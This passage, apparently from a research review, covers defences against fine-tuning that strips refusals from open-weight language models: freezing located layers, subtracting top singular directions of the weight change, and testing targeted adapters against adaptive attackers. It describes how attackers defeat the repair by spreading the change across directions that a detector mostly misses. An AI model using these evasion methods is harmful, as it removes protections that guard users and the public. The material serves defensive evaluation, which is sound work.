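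| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In the first three models, freezing the located layers clearly did better than freezing other layers, so the location was useful. The advantage was smaller in Qwen and negligible in Yi. OLMo-2-13B isn't in the table because five or ten examples weren't enough to remove its refusals in the first place. In Llama, the defence still held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25.

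Lee and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into an ordinary training set of 100, as might happen by accident. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the Llama model with frozen layers refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 0–10% when nothing was frozen and 2–6% for the control. The model with frozen layers also learned the intended task nearly as well as the unrestricted model. When 15% of the examples were harmful, its refusal rate fell to 8–14%.

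The researchers conclude that freezing protects customers whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but does not stop someone who can choose how much harmful data to include. The claim about accidental contamination needs more testing. Five percent of 100 training examples is only five, but five percent of 10,000 is 500. If the number of harmful examples matters more than the percentage, the defence could fail on an ordinary commercial dataset.

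### Repairing the weights after an attack

Lee and colleagues also tried to undo the damage afterwards. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be split into directions, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term combines an input direction v with an output direction u, and σ is the term's size. The repair subtracts the two largest terms, on the assumption that they contain most of what removed refusal.

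After short attacks on four models, this restored refusals to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never restored more than 26%. However, those directions were not matched in size, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of direction mattered.

The repair weakened even under changes not designed to defeat it. In Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after a standard attack, 74% after one that trained more of the weight matrices, and 35% after one that also trained for longer. When an attacker who knew about the repair spread the change over more directions, refusals after the repair fell to zero and 94% to 98% of replies were unsafe. The two largest directions held about 15% of the total squared change in that attack, compared with about 60% in an ordinary one.

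The spread was easy to detect, but most failures of the repair were not. The researchers set the detector's threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, and it flagged only 3 of the 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed involved ordinary attacks. A developer could therefore apply the repair and get no warning that the model was still unsafe.

A different repair kept only the part of the weight change that aligned with the difference between the base and safety-trained weights. Against the attack designed to spread the change, this restored refusals to 94–98%, but a matched control that shrank the whole change by the same amount gave the same result, so the choice of direction added nothing. Against an ordinary attack, the choice of direction helped, with refusals of 88–96% compared with 48–78% for shrinking alone.

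Lee and colleagues draw five checks from all this:

1. Tell the attacker about the defence.
2. Report the range of attack strengths over which the defence works, including where it fails.
3. Test harmless prompts. Adding the refusal direction back to an attacked Qwen model restored refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but it also made the model refuse 66% of harmless ones.
4. Compare the defence with a matched control.
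5. Give the defender something to measure that shows when the defence has failed.

In their own tests, every attack changed the weights by training on the same collection of harmful examples, and none used more than 100 of them. Someone who can only write prompts can't retrain the unprotected layers, so these results don't show that located defences fail against new jailbreak prompts. But a prompt can change activations at many sites at once and may bypass a protected one, so resistance to jailbreak prompts has to be tested separately.

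### A test for targeted adapters

Researchers can turn the same checks into a test for targeted adapters, the small sets of trained weights that developers add at located sites to strengthen refusal. Developers are still proposing such defences. *SLDR* (2026), for example, places a recovery adapter at a few safety-sensitive layers and applies it only under certain conditions.

The developer should choose the sites using one set of prompts and fix the list before seeing any test results. They should then train one adapter at those sites and identical ones at random sites in the same kinds of component, with the same number of weights and the same examples. They should tune the learning rate separately for each version. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads needed a higher rate, so a rate tuned only for the located sites could make the random ones look worse. The developer should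 also match how much the adapters change the residual stream on ordinary prompts.

Training adapters at 19 random sets is enough for a test at the 5% level. If that is impractical, a few random sets can still show when the chosen location makes no difference. An ordinary adapter spread through the whole model is also worth including.

The test attacks should come from families the developer left out of both the search for sites and the training. New prompts from a familiar attack aren't enough. With five families, the developer can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each has been left out once. If the weights will be public, some of the families should involve further training of the model. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests for this, with results for 21 open-weight models under nine attacks. It cites a finding that developers often report resistance to thousands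 of steps of harmful training, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

An adaptive attacker should then get full details of the adapter, including its location and training data, and enough time to use them. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time alone. They built each of six existing defences into each of four models, then continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

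That 72 would include any increase, however small, so comparison with an undefended model is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. But one defence kept harmfulness low in Zephyr-7B throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. Most of these defences don't depend on a located site, so weakening under longer training isn't limited to defences that do. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and ability against the amount of training instead of reporting one stopping point. For a targeted adapter, evaluators should keep doubling the attacker's training until further increases make no difference or the defence fails.

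Over-refusal can make a poor location look good. Suppose the located adapter lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 40% of harmless prompts, while the random one lets through 20% of attacks and refuses 15% of harmless prompts. The located adapter may block more attacks only because it was trained more strongly. The developer should adjust the strength of each adapter on one set of prompts until both refuse the same share of harmless prompts, then compare their attack success rates on another set. Judges should read full replies, including warnings and partial answers, because counting refusal phrases would have hidden most of the benefit in Lee and colleagues' frozen models. Tests of general knowledge and instruction following would show whether the adapter has damaged other abilities.

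Repeating the experiment matters as much as the number of prompts. With OLMo-2-13B, the share of unsafe replies after freezing ranged from 23% to 63% over three runs, so two teams that each ran it once could have reached opposite conclusions. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on two defences in which changing the random seed, data or training set-up was enough to overturn the original claims.

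The number of prompts limits what a single run can show. If p₁ and p₂ are the attack success rates of the two adapters, each tested on n separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For rates of 15% and 25% with 100 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 percentage points, so the 10-point difference is less than twice its standard error. With 400 prompts each, the standard error falls to 2.8 points. Testing both adapters on the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, but measuring how much the result varies from one adapter to another requires repeating the training.

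The developer should judge the location and the defence separately. An adapter that cuts the success rate of unseen attacks from 60% to 15% is useful even if adapters at random sites do equally well, but in that case the gradient ranking didn't contribute to the improvement. If the success rate is 15% with the adapter at the located site and about 35% with adapters at random sites, at the same rate of over-refusal, the ranking helped to choose a better site. If both rates return to 60% once the attacker knows about the adapter, the location was informative but the defence still fails.
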